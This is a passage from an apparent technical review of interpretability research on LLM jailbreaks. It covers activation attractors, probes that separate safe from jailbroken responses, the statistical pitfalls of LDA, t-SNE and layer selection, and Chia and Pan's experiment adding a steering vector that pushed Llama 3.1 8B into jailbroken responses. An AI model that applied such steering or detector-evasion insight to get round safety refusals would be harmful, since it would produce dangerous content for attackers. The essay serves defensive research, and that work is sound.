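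The result provides little evidence about whether one model has separate states. Rotating all the vectors leaves u and d unchanged, so two documents can have the same u and d even if their activations point in completely different directions. The team also found only one resting region, and a safe and a jailbroken state would need at least two.

During the training of Pythia-1.4B, the model's numbers entered the central region between steps 256 and 512 and stayed there. They were also there at step 0, when the weights were still random, but the fitted equation showed that they were only drifting through at that point. Location alone therefore does not establish that a state is stable. The same problem affects studies that infer attractors from clusters.

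### Clusters of related prompts

Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter*. The prompts shared hardly any keywords, but at layer 24 their activations formed four clear groups. Programming languages separated best at layer 19, literature at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27.

The researchers treat each group as an attractor and estimate its location by averaging the activations of its prompts. At each layer, they take the average distance between the groups' averages and subtract the average distance of the prompts from their own group's average. They pick the layer where this difference is greatest, but such a layer always exists, whatever produced the groups.

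They fitted a contracting map to each concept, and in their plots it lands near the real activations. But they allowed only contracting maps, so this is not evidence that the model itself contracts.

Shared meaning could produce the same groups without contraction. Two activations of length 1 at right angles to each other have a cosine similarity of 0. If a layer adds the same vector of length 3 to both, at right angles to each of them, their cosine similarity rises to 0.9, but the distance between them does not change. A layer that detects the topic of both prompts and writes it into the residual stream would have this effect. Prompts on one topic would then appear to converge, but a push away from the group would persist.

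Several of the paper's observations can be explained at least as easily this way. When Chytas and Singh used the model's final layer to turn each group's average into words, *Harry Potter* gave "Hogwarts", "London" and the pound sign, and *The Lord of the Rings* gave "Auckland". English split into two attractors when they combined two datasets written in different styles. Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones, and arithmetic exercises split first by the number of digits and then by operation. For most purposes, these nested groups can be described as topics, subtopics and sub-subtopics, the same structure as a library catalogue, although the researchers see them as a fractal, as one would expect from iterated function systems.

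The groups are useful whatever their origin. Chytas and Singh used them to build a guardrail and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark for making language models forget. TOFU contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and the model first learns all of them. The guardrail stores the average layer-24 activation for each author it should block. When a new activation's cosine similarity to any of these averages exceeds a threshold, the guardrail replaces the answer with a fixed message.

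When the model had to forget two authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 97.67 to 0.48 on a scale to 100, while a combined score for its other abilities stayed at 62.67. With 20 authors, the overlap was 19.54 and the score was 61.34. ECO, a competing method that needs a trained classifier and examples of what the model should retain, did better with 20 authors, with an overlap of 6.94 and a score of 62.35. Simpler retraining by gradient ascent removed the answers about the 20 authors but reduced the score for the model's other abilities to zero.

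This is a good result for a method without any training, but it only tests whether an activation lies near a stored average. The method does not disturb the activation to see whether it returns. The blocked knowledge also remains in the model. A similar guardrail against jailbreaks would have to recognise harmful requests disguised in ways that its stored examples do not include.

The researchers also used the averages for steering. They subtracted a "toxicity attractor" from the activation at every generated token and thereby lowered the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B from 71.60 to 37.66. They motivate this with the equation

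dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x)

in which f describes the model's own dynamics and y is the state they want to reach. The added term pulls x towards y whether or not y was an attractor to begin with. Successful steering of this kind can't show, therefore, that the model had an attractor there before anyone intervened.

### Basins for false answers

Cherukuri and Varshney expect the geometry of hallucinations to depend on the task. They argue that when a question has one correct answer, false answers should collapse towards the model's default state and form a sharp basin. Common misconceptions should produce several basins that overlap with the true answers, because the model has learned the errors as confidently as the facts. Summarisation allows so many acceptable outputs that no clear basin should form.

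They tested this by checking whether an activation lay closer to the average for factual examples or for hallucinated ones. The table gives their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen factual example, so 0.5 is chance. HaluEval QA and MuSiQue are question-answering benchmarks, and TruthfulQA covers misconceptions.

| Model | HaluEval QA | MuSiQue | TruthfulQA | HaluEval summaries |
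|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.607 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | – | 0.944 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | – | 0.939 | – |

The four small models fit the prediction fairly well. In the two larger models the order is reversed, with misconceptions easy to separate and ordinary questions hard. The samples for these models were much smaller, and the confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval QA runs from 0.503 to 0.731, so that figure alone doesn't support much of a conclusion. But the paper's claim that TruthfulQA results stay near 0.5 in all models doesn't match its own numbers.

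The perfect scores are also somewhat suspect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best layer for MuSiQue was layer 1, where activations have had almost no chance to converge. The prompt template includes the answer, and the labels come from the dataset, so a difference in wording between the dataset's true and false answers could be enough to tell them apart.

The theory defines the centre of a basin as the average activation for nearly empty prompts, but the separation tests use the average over hallucinated examples. These tests show that hallucinated examples have a different average from the other examples, which does not mean that hallucinations have drifted towards the default state.

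A theorem in the paper also sits badly with the data. It concerns the ratio of the variance among factual activations to the variance among hallucinated ones:

ρ ≥ C log(|𝒜| + 1)

Here |𝒜| is the number of valid answers and C is a constant that depends on the model. Under this bound, tasks with more valid answers should have larger ratios. But the smaller Llama model had ratios of 4.55 and 10.00 on the two question-answering benchmarks, where each question has one valid answer, and 1.45 on summaries, where the paper treats the number of valid answers as infinite. The bound could hold only if C changed drastically from task to task.

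Cherukuri and Varshney did intervene as well. They moved factual activations towards the average for hallucinations,

h(α) = (1 − α) h + α μ

and report a rising probability of hallucination. Their main description of the method has a classifier, trained to tell the two groups apart, assign this probability. Its verdict changes along such a line almost by construction. An appendix describes a better version, in which they added the vector while the model was generating text, and they compared it with a random and an orthogonal direction. This can show that the direction influences the model. To show a basin, they would have had to push activations out of the supposed region and see whether they came back.

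They came closer to this by tracking how often activations in Llama 3.2 1B left the region after entering it, using HaluEval QA. Activations that stay in a region without being pushed may be stable there, or the later layers may not change them much in the relevant directions.

### Small differences during generation

All these experiments follow activations through the layers or compare them at one layer. Jaca and colleagues also looked at generation. They changed the starting vectors of a prompt very slightly, had the model always choose the most probable token, and compared the result with an undisturbed run.

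In about 90 per cent of the pairs, both runs began with the same words. While the text matched, the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

The initial phase is, in one respect, a return to a stable state. Choosing a token works like rounding a number, so if the small difference doesn't change which token ranks highest, the next input is the same in both runs. But the difference remains in the prompt's vectors, which attention continues to use, and many tokens later it may change the choice between tokens with similar scores.

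The team tested this explanation by restricting attention to the most recent tokens. With a window of one token the runs never separated, and with very small windows they separated almost immediately. At intermediate sizes, identical new text pushed the altered prompt out of the window before it had changed any output token, so the runs stayed together permanently. With larger windows the altered prompt remained in the window and the runs did separate, though later than with very small windows. A model can therefore recover completely from a disturbance once the source is outside its attention window. A jailbreak prompt normally stays inside that window for the whole response, so continued compliance may only show that the prompt is still affecting the output.

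Jaca and colleagues interpret the separation as a sign of chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, at a rate given by the largest Lyapunov exponent. They could not estimate this exponent robustly because the distance grew in jumps, which an exponential curve fitted poorly. Sensitivity to tiny changes seems well established for the model they used, but chaos in the strict sense is less certain. When the top token is always chosen, a tiny change can switch which token that is, and the changed word could make two texts diverge even if nothing else about the model were chaotic.

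They also found a pattern that resembles semi-stable states. When they plotted which moments in a generated text had similar activations, they saw blocks in which the activations stayed in one region before moving abruptly to another. The moves often coincided with a change of subject. As with the concept clusters, a text that stays on one subject would produce such blocks even if nothing held the activations in place, and the team did not push the activations to test whether anything did.

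The team also found that distances between individual activations were noisy and often had little to do with differences in meaning. Windows of several tokens or embeddings of whole sentences gave more informative measurements, and they conclude that one vector does not adequately describe the model's state during generation. This affects anyone who reads a single activation, as Chia and Pan do.

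### From ordinary text to jailbreaks

None of the studies covered here compared safe with jailbroken responses, so their findings about stability concern other distinctions. The interpolation experiment by Janiak and colleagues would be the easiest to adapt. A researcher could interpolate between the activations of a failed and a successful jailbreak attempt and look for a flat stretch at each end of the resulting curve. A jump between the flat stretches would not be enough to show a barrier related to safety, because the median curve for unrelated passages from books also has one. The researcher would also need to interpolate between two failed attempts and between two successful ones, on equally different topics. If those curves showed the same jump, the barrier would be unrelated to safety.

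## Separating safe from jailbroken responses in a few dimensions

To test whether a jailbreak state is stable, researchers first need a way to tell from an activation whether the model is in that state. They usually look for a few directions along which activations before jailbroken responses differ from those before safe ones. Such directions are easy to find even when there is no real difference, so the main difficulty is ruling out spurious separations.

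### From prompts to a held-out test

The procedure starts with a collection of jailbreak attempts, each with a judge's label and a last-token activation. A training set drawn from these attempts determines the directions, and the remaining attempts form the test set.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and had an automatic grader label the responses. They balanced the data so that half of the attempts had succeeded, trained probes on 80 per cent of it and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted success with over 80 per cent accuracy in three of five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and with at least 70 per cent in the other two. These figures may be somewhat too high because each request occurs in many versions. A random split can put one version in the training set and another in the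 test set, so a probe can do well by recognising requests that the model tends to answer.

The choice of labels matters at least as much. Many studies compare harmful prompts with harmless ones rather than successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a score on harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it to 100 harmful requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak template. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 27 of them. The score still distinguished wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.803. Its AUROC for distinguishing the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.220, so successful jailbreaks mostly scored as less harmful than failed ones. A score trained on the outcomes instead had an AUROC of 0.930 on requests outside its training data. Both scores used attention weights, not the residual stream. These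 numbers are imprecise because there were only 27 successes, but a good harmfulness detector clearly can't replace a classifier trained on outcomes.

The test set must also play no part in any choice, including the choice of layer. Suppose a researcher tries 64 probes, two for each of 32 layers, and keeps the one that does best on 400 test prompts. Even if none of the probes has learned anything, the best of 64 independent ones would score about 56 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoided this by using only the training data to choose the layer each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts he held out, so a single "best" layer should not be given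 much weight.

### Four ways to find a direction

Let m be the difference in means, the average jailbroken activation minus the average safe one. Let S be the within-group covariance matrix, which measures how much activations with the same label vary in each direction.

PCA looks for the direction of greatest overall variance. If T is the covariance matrix of all the activations together, the first axis is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

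vᵀ T v

Each further axis does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't produce a separation by fitting them. If the two groups are distinct in a PCA plot, that is fairly trustworthy evidence that they differ, though the plot doesn't show why. If they aren't distinct, that is only weak evidence that they don't differ, because a small but consistent difference can lie outside the first few axes. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), a "PCA probe" for harmful prompts uses the labels only to set a threshold halfway between the two groups' medians on the first axis.

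Some researchers apply PCA to the differences between paired prompts, one from each group. PCA first subtracts the average of these differences, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. That average is m, the difference in means, so PCA describes how individual pairs deviate from m and may miss m itself. A singular value decomposition without this subtraction keeps m.

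The second method uses m directly. A simple classifier assigns a new activation to the group whose average is nearer, which amounts to projecting it onto m and putting the threshold halfway between the averages. This doesn't require estimating S, which helps when data are scarce. But m includes every average difference between the groups, so if successful jailbreaks tend to be longer, more theatrical and more often about hacking, m includes those differences too. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such mixtures explain some odd side effects of steering, and mentions earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests. The method also misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged, such as one group being more spread out than the other.

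LDA takes the spread into account. It maximises the squared gap between the projected averages relative to the variance within the groups:

(wᵀ m)² / (wᵀ S w)

The solution is w = S⁻¹m, up to a scale factor. LDA gives little weight to a direction in which activations with the same label vary a lot, even if the group averages are far apart along it. It yields at most C − 1 axes for C groups, because C averages span at most C − 1 dimensions. For example, two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. Comparing safe with jailbroken activations therefore gives a single axis. A three-dimensional LDA plot needs at least four groups, and some of its axes may reflect what distinguishes the additional groups.

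A linear probe adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Logistic regression, the most common kind, minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀh + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y is +1 for jailbroken and −1 for safe, and λ penalises large weights. Support vector machines, which Chia and Pan used, look for the boundary with the widest margin instead. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same S, logistic regression approaches the LDA direction as the data increase. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes probes of this kind for harmful prompts, with 3,600 training and 400 validation examples. Their accuracy rose from 76 per cent in shallow layers to a peak of 93 per cent in later ones. The weights w then serve as the "harmfulness vector" of each layer. Geometrically, w is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, and that need not be the direction from one group to the other.

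### An example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, the safe activations average (0, 0) and the jailbroken ones average (3, 1), so m = (3, 1). The two groups are equally large and have bell-shaped distributions. Within each group, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 0.25, or standard deviations of 3 and 0.5.

For PCA we need the total covariance, which is S plus a quarter of mmᵀ. Its entries are 11.25 and 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.75 off it. The first axis of this matrix lies only 4 degrees from the first coordinate, since that is where most of the variance is. LDA divides each component of m by the variance within the groups:

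w = (3/9, 1/0.25) = (1/3, 4)

This points almost straight along the second coordinate. For each axis, the table gives the separation (the distance between the group averages divided by the typical deviation within a group) and the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the averages.

| Axis | Angle from the first coordinate | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PCA axis | 4° | 1.02 | 70% |
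| Difference in means | 18° | 1.11 | 71% |
| LDA | 85° | 2.24 | 87% |

LDA separates the groups about twice as well as the other two methods, but its direction, w, is 67 degrees away from the difference in means, so moving along it doesn't lead from one group's average to the other's. If we start at the safe average and move along w until the LDA score equals that of the jailbroken average, we reach about (0.10, 1.24). An LDA classifier would count this point as typically jailbroken, but along the first coordinate it is only 3 per cent of the way to the jailbroken average.

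Whether that matters depends on which coordinate determines the model's response. A push along w is the efficient one if it is the second coordinate, but will have almost no effect on the response if it is the first, even though the classifier's output will indicate a complete change of state.

Many different directions can also give high accuracy. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that developers had trained further. The further training had rotated the difference in means by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027.

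### From the reduced space back to the model

To push a model along a direction found in the reduced space, a researcher has to convert it back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Let W be the projection matrix, with one row for each original dimension and one column for each axis. An activation h has the reduced coordinates Wᵀh, so the difference in means becomes Wᵀm. The obvious way back, which Chia and Pan took, is to multiply by the same weights again:

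W Wᵀ m

If the columns of W are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this is the projection of m onto the subspace, the part of the difference that the chosen axes capture. PCA's axes are orthonormal, but LDA's usually aren't, because programs commonly scale them so that the variance within groups is 1 along each axis, and LDA doesn't require them to be at right angles.

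In the example, this scaling turns w into about (0.15, 1.79), so W Wᵀ m is (1/3, 4), which has a length of 4.0. That is longer than m itself, which has a length of 3.2. The true projection of m onto that axis is (0.10, 1.24), with a length of 1.2. With a single axis, W Wᵀ m still has the correct direction, and a smaller multiplier can correct its length.

With several axes, the direction can also be wrong. Suppose a third group with the same spread gives LDA a second axis. The two axes now cover the whole plane, so converting m back should return (3, 1). But with this scaling, W Wᵀ equals S⁻¹, so the result is again (1/3, 4), which is 67 degrees from the correct direction.

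The general formula for a projection is

W (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ m

This formula gives the correct projection onto any set of axes. Wang, Miehling and their co-workers use a version with a pseudoinverse, which also handles redundant directions, to remove a whole subspace from a model's activations. For a single LDA axis, though, the correct projection still points along w, not m. Anyone who wants m, the path between the groups, can compute it from the original activations without any reduction.

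### What a t-SNE plot can show

With t-SNE there is no W to convert back. The method places a dot on a plane for each activation and moves the dots until neighbours in the original space are also neighbours on the plane. For each pair of activations it computes a similarity p(i,j), which falls off quickly with their distance. It computes a corresponding similarity for the dots,

q(i,j) = (1 + ‖y(i) − y(j)‖²)⁻¹ / Z

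where y(i) is the position of dot i and Z makes all the q's add up to 1. Then it minimises

Σ p(i,j) log(p(i,j) / q(i,j))

This formula uses the dots' positions only to calculate the distances between them. If we rotate the finished picture by 90 degrees or flip it over, the sum stays the same, so neither axis has a meaning of its own. Two groups that lie side by side could just as well lie one above the other. A score calculated along the first axis alone, such as the one in Chia and Pan's study, would be high for the first picture and near zero for the second. Some programs start from a PCA layout, and the finished picture may inherit some of its orientation, but the formula does nothing to preserve it.

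Distances on the plane are hardly more informative. The p's depend on a distance scale that is wider where activations are sparse and narrower where they are dense, so that each activation has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. Tight and loose groups can therefore end up the same size on the plane. For any two activations that are far apart, p is practically zero however far apart they are, so the gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how different they are. Different perplexities or random starting positions can also give different pictures, and with a low perplexity even random noise tends to form clumps.

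A t-SNE plot can suggest that activations with the same label are often close neighbours. A researcher can check this by counting how often an activation's nearest neighbours in the original 4,096 dimensions share its label. Standard t-SNE can't add a new activation to an existing plot, so researchers can't run the usual test on held-out prompts.

### Why clean clusters are easy to get

A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided they are in general position, meaning not specially arranged. With n points beyond that limit, some labellings become impossible, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts those that remain. For a boundary that may lie anywhere, the number is

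2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and a straight line can separate 14 of them. With six points it is 32 out of 64, exactly half.

The chance that a random labelling is separable falls to one half at n = 2(d + 1), or about twice the number of dimensions. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) likewise gives twice the dimension as the expected number of random patterns that one can separate. In high dimensions, the chance drops abruptly around this point. According to an approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a boundary in 4,096 dimensions could separate more than 98 per cent of the random labellings of 8,000 prompts, but only about 1 per cent of those of 8,400. A study with a few thousand prompts is far below the threshold, so a flat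 boundary could separate its prompts without error even if they were labelled by tossing a coin.

Real activations are not scattered at random, which helps somewhat. If they all lie in a smaller subspace, Cover's count applies with that subspace's dimension, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out. With 500 dimensions, the threshold would be about 1,000 prompts. But activations probably lie only near such a subspace, and a classifier without a penalty on large weights can exploit even tiny deviations from it.

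LDA plots are especially likely to mislead when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. With 2,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, there are directions in which all training prompts with the same label have the same value. The variance within the groups is zero in those directions, so the ratio that LDA maximises has no upper limit, and each group can shrink to a single dot. S also has no inverse, so programs either add a small amount to every variance or apply PCA first. How clean the plot looks depends largely on that choice.

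Even the difference in means overfits. If 1,000 activations with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance are assigned at random to two groups of 500, the groups' averages will differ slightly in every coordinate. These differences add up to a gap of about four times the standard deviation within each group along the line between the averages. A threshold halfway along that line classifies about 98 per cent of these activations correctly, but only about half of new ones. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the effect smaller, but a plot of the training data can't show by how much.

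### Controls

A control with random labels should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Luo and colleagues shuffled the labels for their classifier of jailbreak outcomes and got an average AUROC of 0.497 ± 0.072. The average is at chance, as it should be, but the spread shows that 27 successes can establish little, since a result of 0.57 would not be unusual with random labels.

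Comparing probes with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text shows how much of the separation requires activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from ordinary prompts. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on prompts from the same sources, but classifiers using simple word statistics were over 95 per cent accurate in most of the same comparisons. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 75 to 91 per cent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy returned to 96 per cent or more on the two collections with reported results, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

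Activations add more to what the text alone reveals when safe and unsafe prompts are worded alike. Tsatsos tested this on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. His probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set of prompts the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the safe prompts that sounded harmful. Luo and colleagues predicted actual jailbreak outcomes on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection modelled on real users' attempts. They report scores of 0.725 for internal measurements and 0.651 for word counts, with an uncertainty interval of 0.016 to 0.139 for the difference. The internal measurements therefore seem to contain some information about the outcome that word counts miss, though perhaps not much.

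Held-out prompts are a weaker test if they come from the same collections as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. With a random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole collection at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Several collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could succeed by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the collection from the activations with 89 per cent accuracy. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but the result is unfavourable to products of this kind.

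The most relevant test of a general jailbreak state uses types of jailbreak that were absent from training. Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the ten most successful methods, holding out one at a time. Mean accuracy on the held-out methods was typically under 70 per cent, and on many of them the probes did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction that leads to a common jailbreak state. Luo and colleagues got better results, scoring 0.875 on held-out types and 0.930 otherwise, but all their types were templates around the same set of requests, and they don't claim that the results transfer to other kinds of attack.

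A more flexible classifier doesn't reliably detect more jailbreaks. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), making the readout sixteen times as wide raised the share detected from 72.2 to 78.0 per cent in a Llama model but lowered it from 63.6 to 55.7 per cent in OLMo3.

Finally, the two groups should have the same mix of topics, lengths and jailbreak types. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, length mattered little, and a classifier using length alone reached an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62. Jailbreak type mattered much more. A baseline based on how often each type of template succeeds came within 0.156 of their classifier. When they used a stricter judge, which counted 14 successes instead of 27, they could no longer tell whether the classifier had learned anything beyond those success rates. A direction that separates successful from failed attempts within a single type of jailbreak, on the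 same requests, would be much stronger evidence.

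## An attempt to find a jailbreak state and push a model into it

In March 2025, Chia and Pan looked for a direction that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and used it to push the model. They work at the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other security services. Their aim was defensive, because a system that recognises a jailbreak state might be able to neutralise it before the model writes anything harmful.

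They propose three hypotheses. The first is that activations contain a robust, measurable signal of whether the model is in a safe or a jailbroken state. The second is that a projection chosen to separate the two states will reveal a subspace for each. The third is that the difference between these subspaces yields a vector that induces a jailbroken state when added to the activations of a safe run.

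All three hypotheses could hold without attractors, in a model where safe and jailbroken activations merely differ on average and a push has an effect proportional to its size. Chia and Pan bring in attractors only in their interpretation, where they read a lasting shift in later layers as a possible sign that the push has moved the model into another stable state.

### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

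The prompts came from a public collection of jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other websites. Chia and Pan drew 1,000 at random from those listed as successful and 850 from those listed as failures, and added malicious questions about cybersecurity. They then relabelled the prompts using GPT-4o's verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's responses, but don't report how many changed groups.

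It is also unclear how they combined prompts and questions. They mention appending five randomly selected questions, which could mean that each jailbreak text appears five times, each time with a different question. A random split would then have the same weakness as in the study by Kirch and colleagues, but with repeated jailbreak texts instead of repeated requests.

At each of the 32 layers, they read the last-token activation before and after the attention block. For each of these 64 readings, they trained a support vector machine classifier on 80 per cent of the data and kept the rest for testing. The best classifier using activations from after attention, at layer 9, was right 69.4 per cent of the time. The best one using activations from before attention, at the final layer, reached 68.1 per cent. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on text embeddings, vectors that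 a separate, much smaller model computes from the prompt alone. It reached 56.4 per cent.

If the test set contained 370 prompts, a fifth of 1,850, each of these figures is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 percentage points. The 13-point gap between activations and embeddings is therefore probably real. The 1.3-point gap between the two best probes amounts to five prompts, which is weak evidence for preferring layer 9 to the final layer. In Tsatsos's experiments on the same model, the best layer also changed with the choice of prompts. Choosing the best of 64 probes also slightly inflates the result.

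Chia and Pan conclude that the activations are more informative about the model's state than the meaning or syntax of the prompt. This somewhat overstates what their comparison shows. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces only 384 numbers per text and by default ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, so it would cut off many long role-play prompts. Llama processes the whole text and captures its meaning better. Its activations could therefore predict the outcome better because they describe the prompt better, even if they contained no information about how Llama would respond. One check would be to predict Llama's outcomes from the activations of a different model of similar size. If those predicted the outcomes equally well, the signal would be about the prompt.

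Chia and Pan's accuracy of 69.4 per cent is low compared with that of probes for harmful prompts. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report up to 99 per cent accuracy for features associated with harmful prompting, which they read from intermediate layers before the model generates anything. These features persist even when the model goes on to comply. Chia and Pan tried to predict whether the model would comply, which seems to be harder than recognising a harmful request. The results of Luo and colleagues also suggest that these are different tasks.

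The task becomes easier once the response has begun. In a student thesis at Dartmouth College, Xu added attack suffixes to harmful prompts and compared the ones that Llama 3.2 1B accepted with those it refused. The activations came from the first eight tokens of the response, by which time a model has often started to apologise or comply. The detector's AUROC was 0.960, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many alarms are false, was only 0.587. A detector can therefore rank responses well and still be hard to use with a fixed threshold. The contrast between accepted and refused prompts also peaked at layer 9, but probably by coincidence, since this model has only 16 layers and its layer 9 is past the middle.

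Some of the errors in Chia and Pan's probes may come from the labels. Suppose GPT-4o gets 10 per cent of its verdicts wrong, at random. A perfect classifier would then score 90 per cent, and one that scored 69.4 per cent would really be right about 74 per cent of the time. Prompts that work only some of the time lower the maximum score further. The evidence thus reasonably supports the "measurable" part of the first hypothesis, but the "robust" part would require tests on other collections and other types of jailbreak.

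### Clear clusters from a weak signal

For the second hypothesis, Chia and Pan projected the layer 9 activations onto three axes chosen to separate four groups: safe before attention, jailbroken before attention, safe after attention and jailbroken after attention. They didn't name the method at first, but a revised version of the paper, which adds Swee Liang Wong as an author, identifies it as linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This fits the use of three axes for four groups.

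The plot shows what they call "well-defined clusters" for each state. It is hard to reconcile these with the probe. For two equally large, bell-shaped groups, a classifier with 69.4 per cent accuracy corresponds to averages about one standard deviation apart:

Φ(D/2) = 0.694, so D ≈ 1.0

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Two bell curves at this distance share about 61 per cent of their area. In a plot they would look like one elongated cloud.

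The most likely explanation is that the plot shows the same prompts that were used to find the axes. Two activations from each of 1,850 prompts make 3,700, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so LDA could produce clusters like these even from random labels. A fairer plot would use 80 per cent of the prompts to find the axes and show only the other 20 per cent. Judging by the probe's results, the safe and jailbroken dots should overlap heavily in that plot.

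Four groups also make the plot look more orderly than two would. The activations before and after attention come from different normalisation steps, each with its own learned weights, so they would probably form separate clusters for any prompts. This difference may well be larger than the one between safe and jailbroken activations, and at least one of the three axes is probably devoted to it.

Chia and Pan then computed the vector δ for their push. They took the difference between the average jailbroken and average safe activations after attention in the three-dimensional space, then multiplied it by the projection weights to get back to 4,096 numbers. With LDA's axes, the result can point well away from the line between the two averages. They don't report the obvious comparison with the ordinary difference in means at layer 9, so it is unclear whether going through three dimensions helped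 or weakened the push.

### How 99 prompts became nine

To test the third hypothesis, which concerns behaviour, Chia and Pan added αδ to the layer-9 activations of prompts labelled safe and used GPT-4o to judge whether the new responses were jailbroken. They don't report the value of α, which sets the strength of the push, or how the length of αδ compared with that of the activations.

To save computing time, they began with a pilot. They ran the prompts twice with the push and kept those that gave a jailbroken response both times. This left 99 prompts, which they describe as having successfully moved from safe to jailbroken. They collected five more responses with the push and ten without it for each of these prompts. The difference between responses with and without the push was statistically significant for nine of the 99 prompts.

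Chia and Pan summarise this result as jailbreaks in "roughly 9% of tested prompts", or nine of 99. But those 99 were the prompts that had already produced jailbroken responses twice under the push. Chia and Pan don't state how many prompts entered the pilot. If it was 850, the nine make up about 1 per cent. Neither percentage measures how often the push worked, because both count prompts that passed a significance test, not responses.

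The pilot had no runs without the push, so it also selected prompts that sometimes succeed unaided. Let p be the probability that a prompt gets a jailbroken response without any help. If a single response determined its label, the prompt has a chance of

(1 − p) × p²

of first counting as safe and then passing both pilot rounds even if the push does nothing at all. For p = 0.5 this is 12.5 per cent. A hundred such prompts would therefore contribute 12 or 13 apparent transitions. Many of the 99 may simply be unreliable jailbreaks that happened to fail when they got their label.

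The main test addresses this problem by using new responses, so prompts gain no advantage from lucky pilot results, and by including runs without the push. For each prompt, Chia and Pan used a one-sided Fisher's exact test. This calculates how often chance alone would produce at least as many jailbroken responses in the pushed runs as were observed, with the total number of jailbroken responses across both sets of runs held fixed.

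If a prompt has four jailbroken responses in the five pushed runs and two in the ten control runs, six of its 15 runs are jailbroken. There are 5,005 ways to choose six runs from 15. In 225 of these, exactly four of the six are pushed runs, and in another ten, all five pushed runs are included. The p-value is therefore 235/5,005, or 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three jailbroken control runs instead of two, it would be 0.100. The table shows the maximum number of jailbroken control runs a prompt can have and still pass. The last column gives the limit for five control runs, the number used in the later test of a random vector.

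| Jailbroken among 5 pushed runs | Limit among 10 control runs | p-value at that limit | Limit among 5 control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.022 | cannot pass |
| 2 or fewer | cannot pass | – | cannot pass |

A prompt that succeeded in half of its ten control runs could not pass the test, even if every pushed run was jailbroken. The test excludes the least reliable prompts from the pilot but also misses any effect the push may have had on them.

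With 99 tests, some prompts should pass by luck. If the push has no effect and a prompt has the same chance of success in every run, its probability of passing is at most 2.1 per cent, which occurs when that chance is about 45 per cent. (The maximum is below 5 per cent because so few runs allow only a few different p-values.) We should therefore expect at most about two false positives in 99 tests. If the runs are independent, the probability of nine or more is less than one in a thousand. The push had an effect, and this is the study's best evidence for the third hypothesis.

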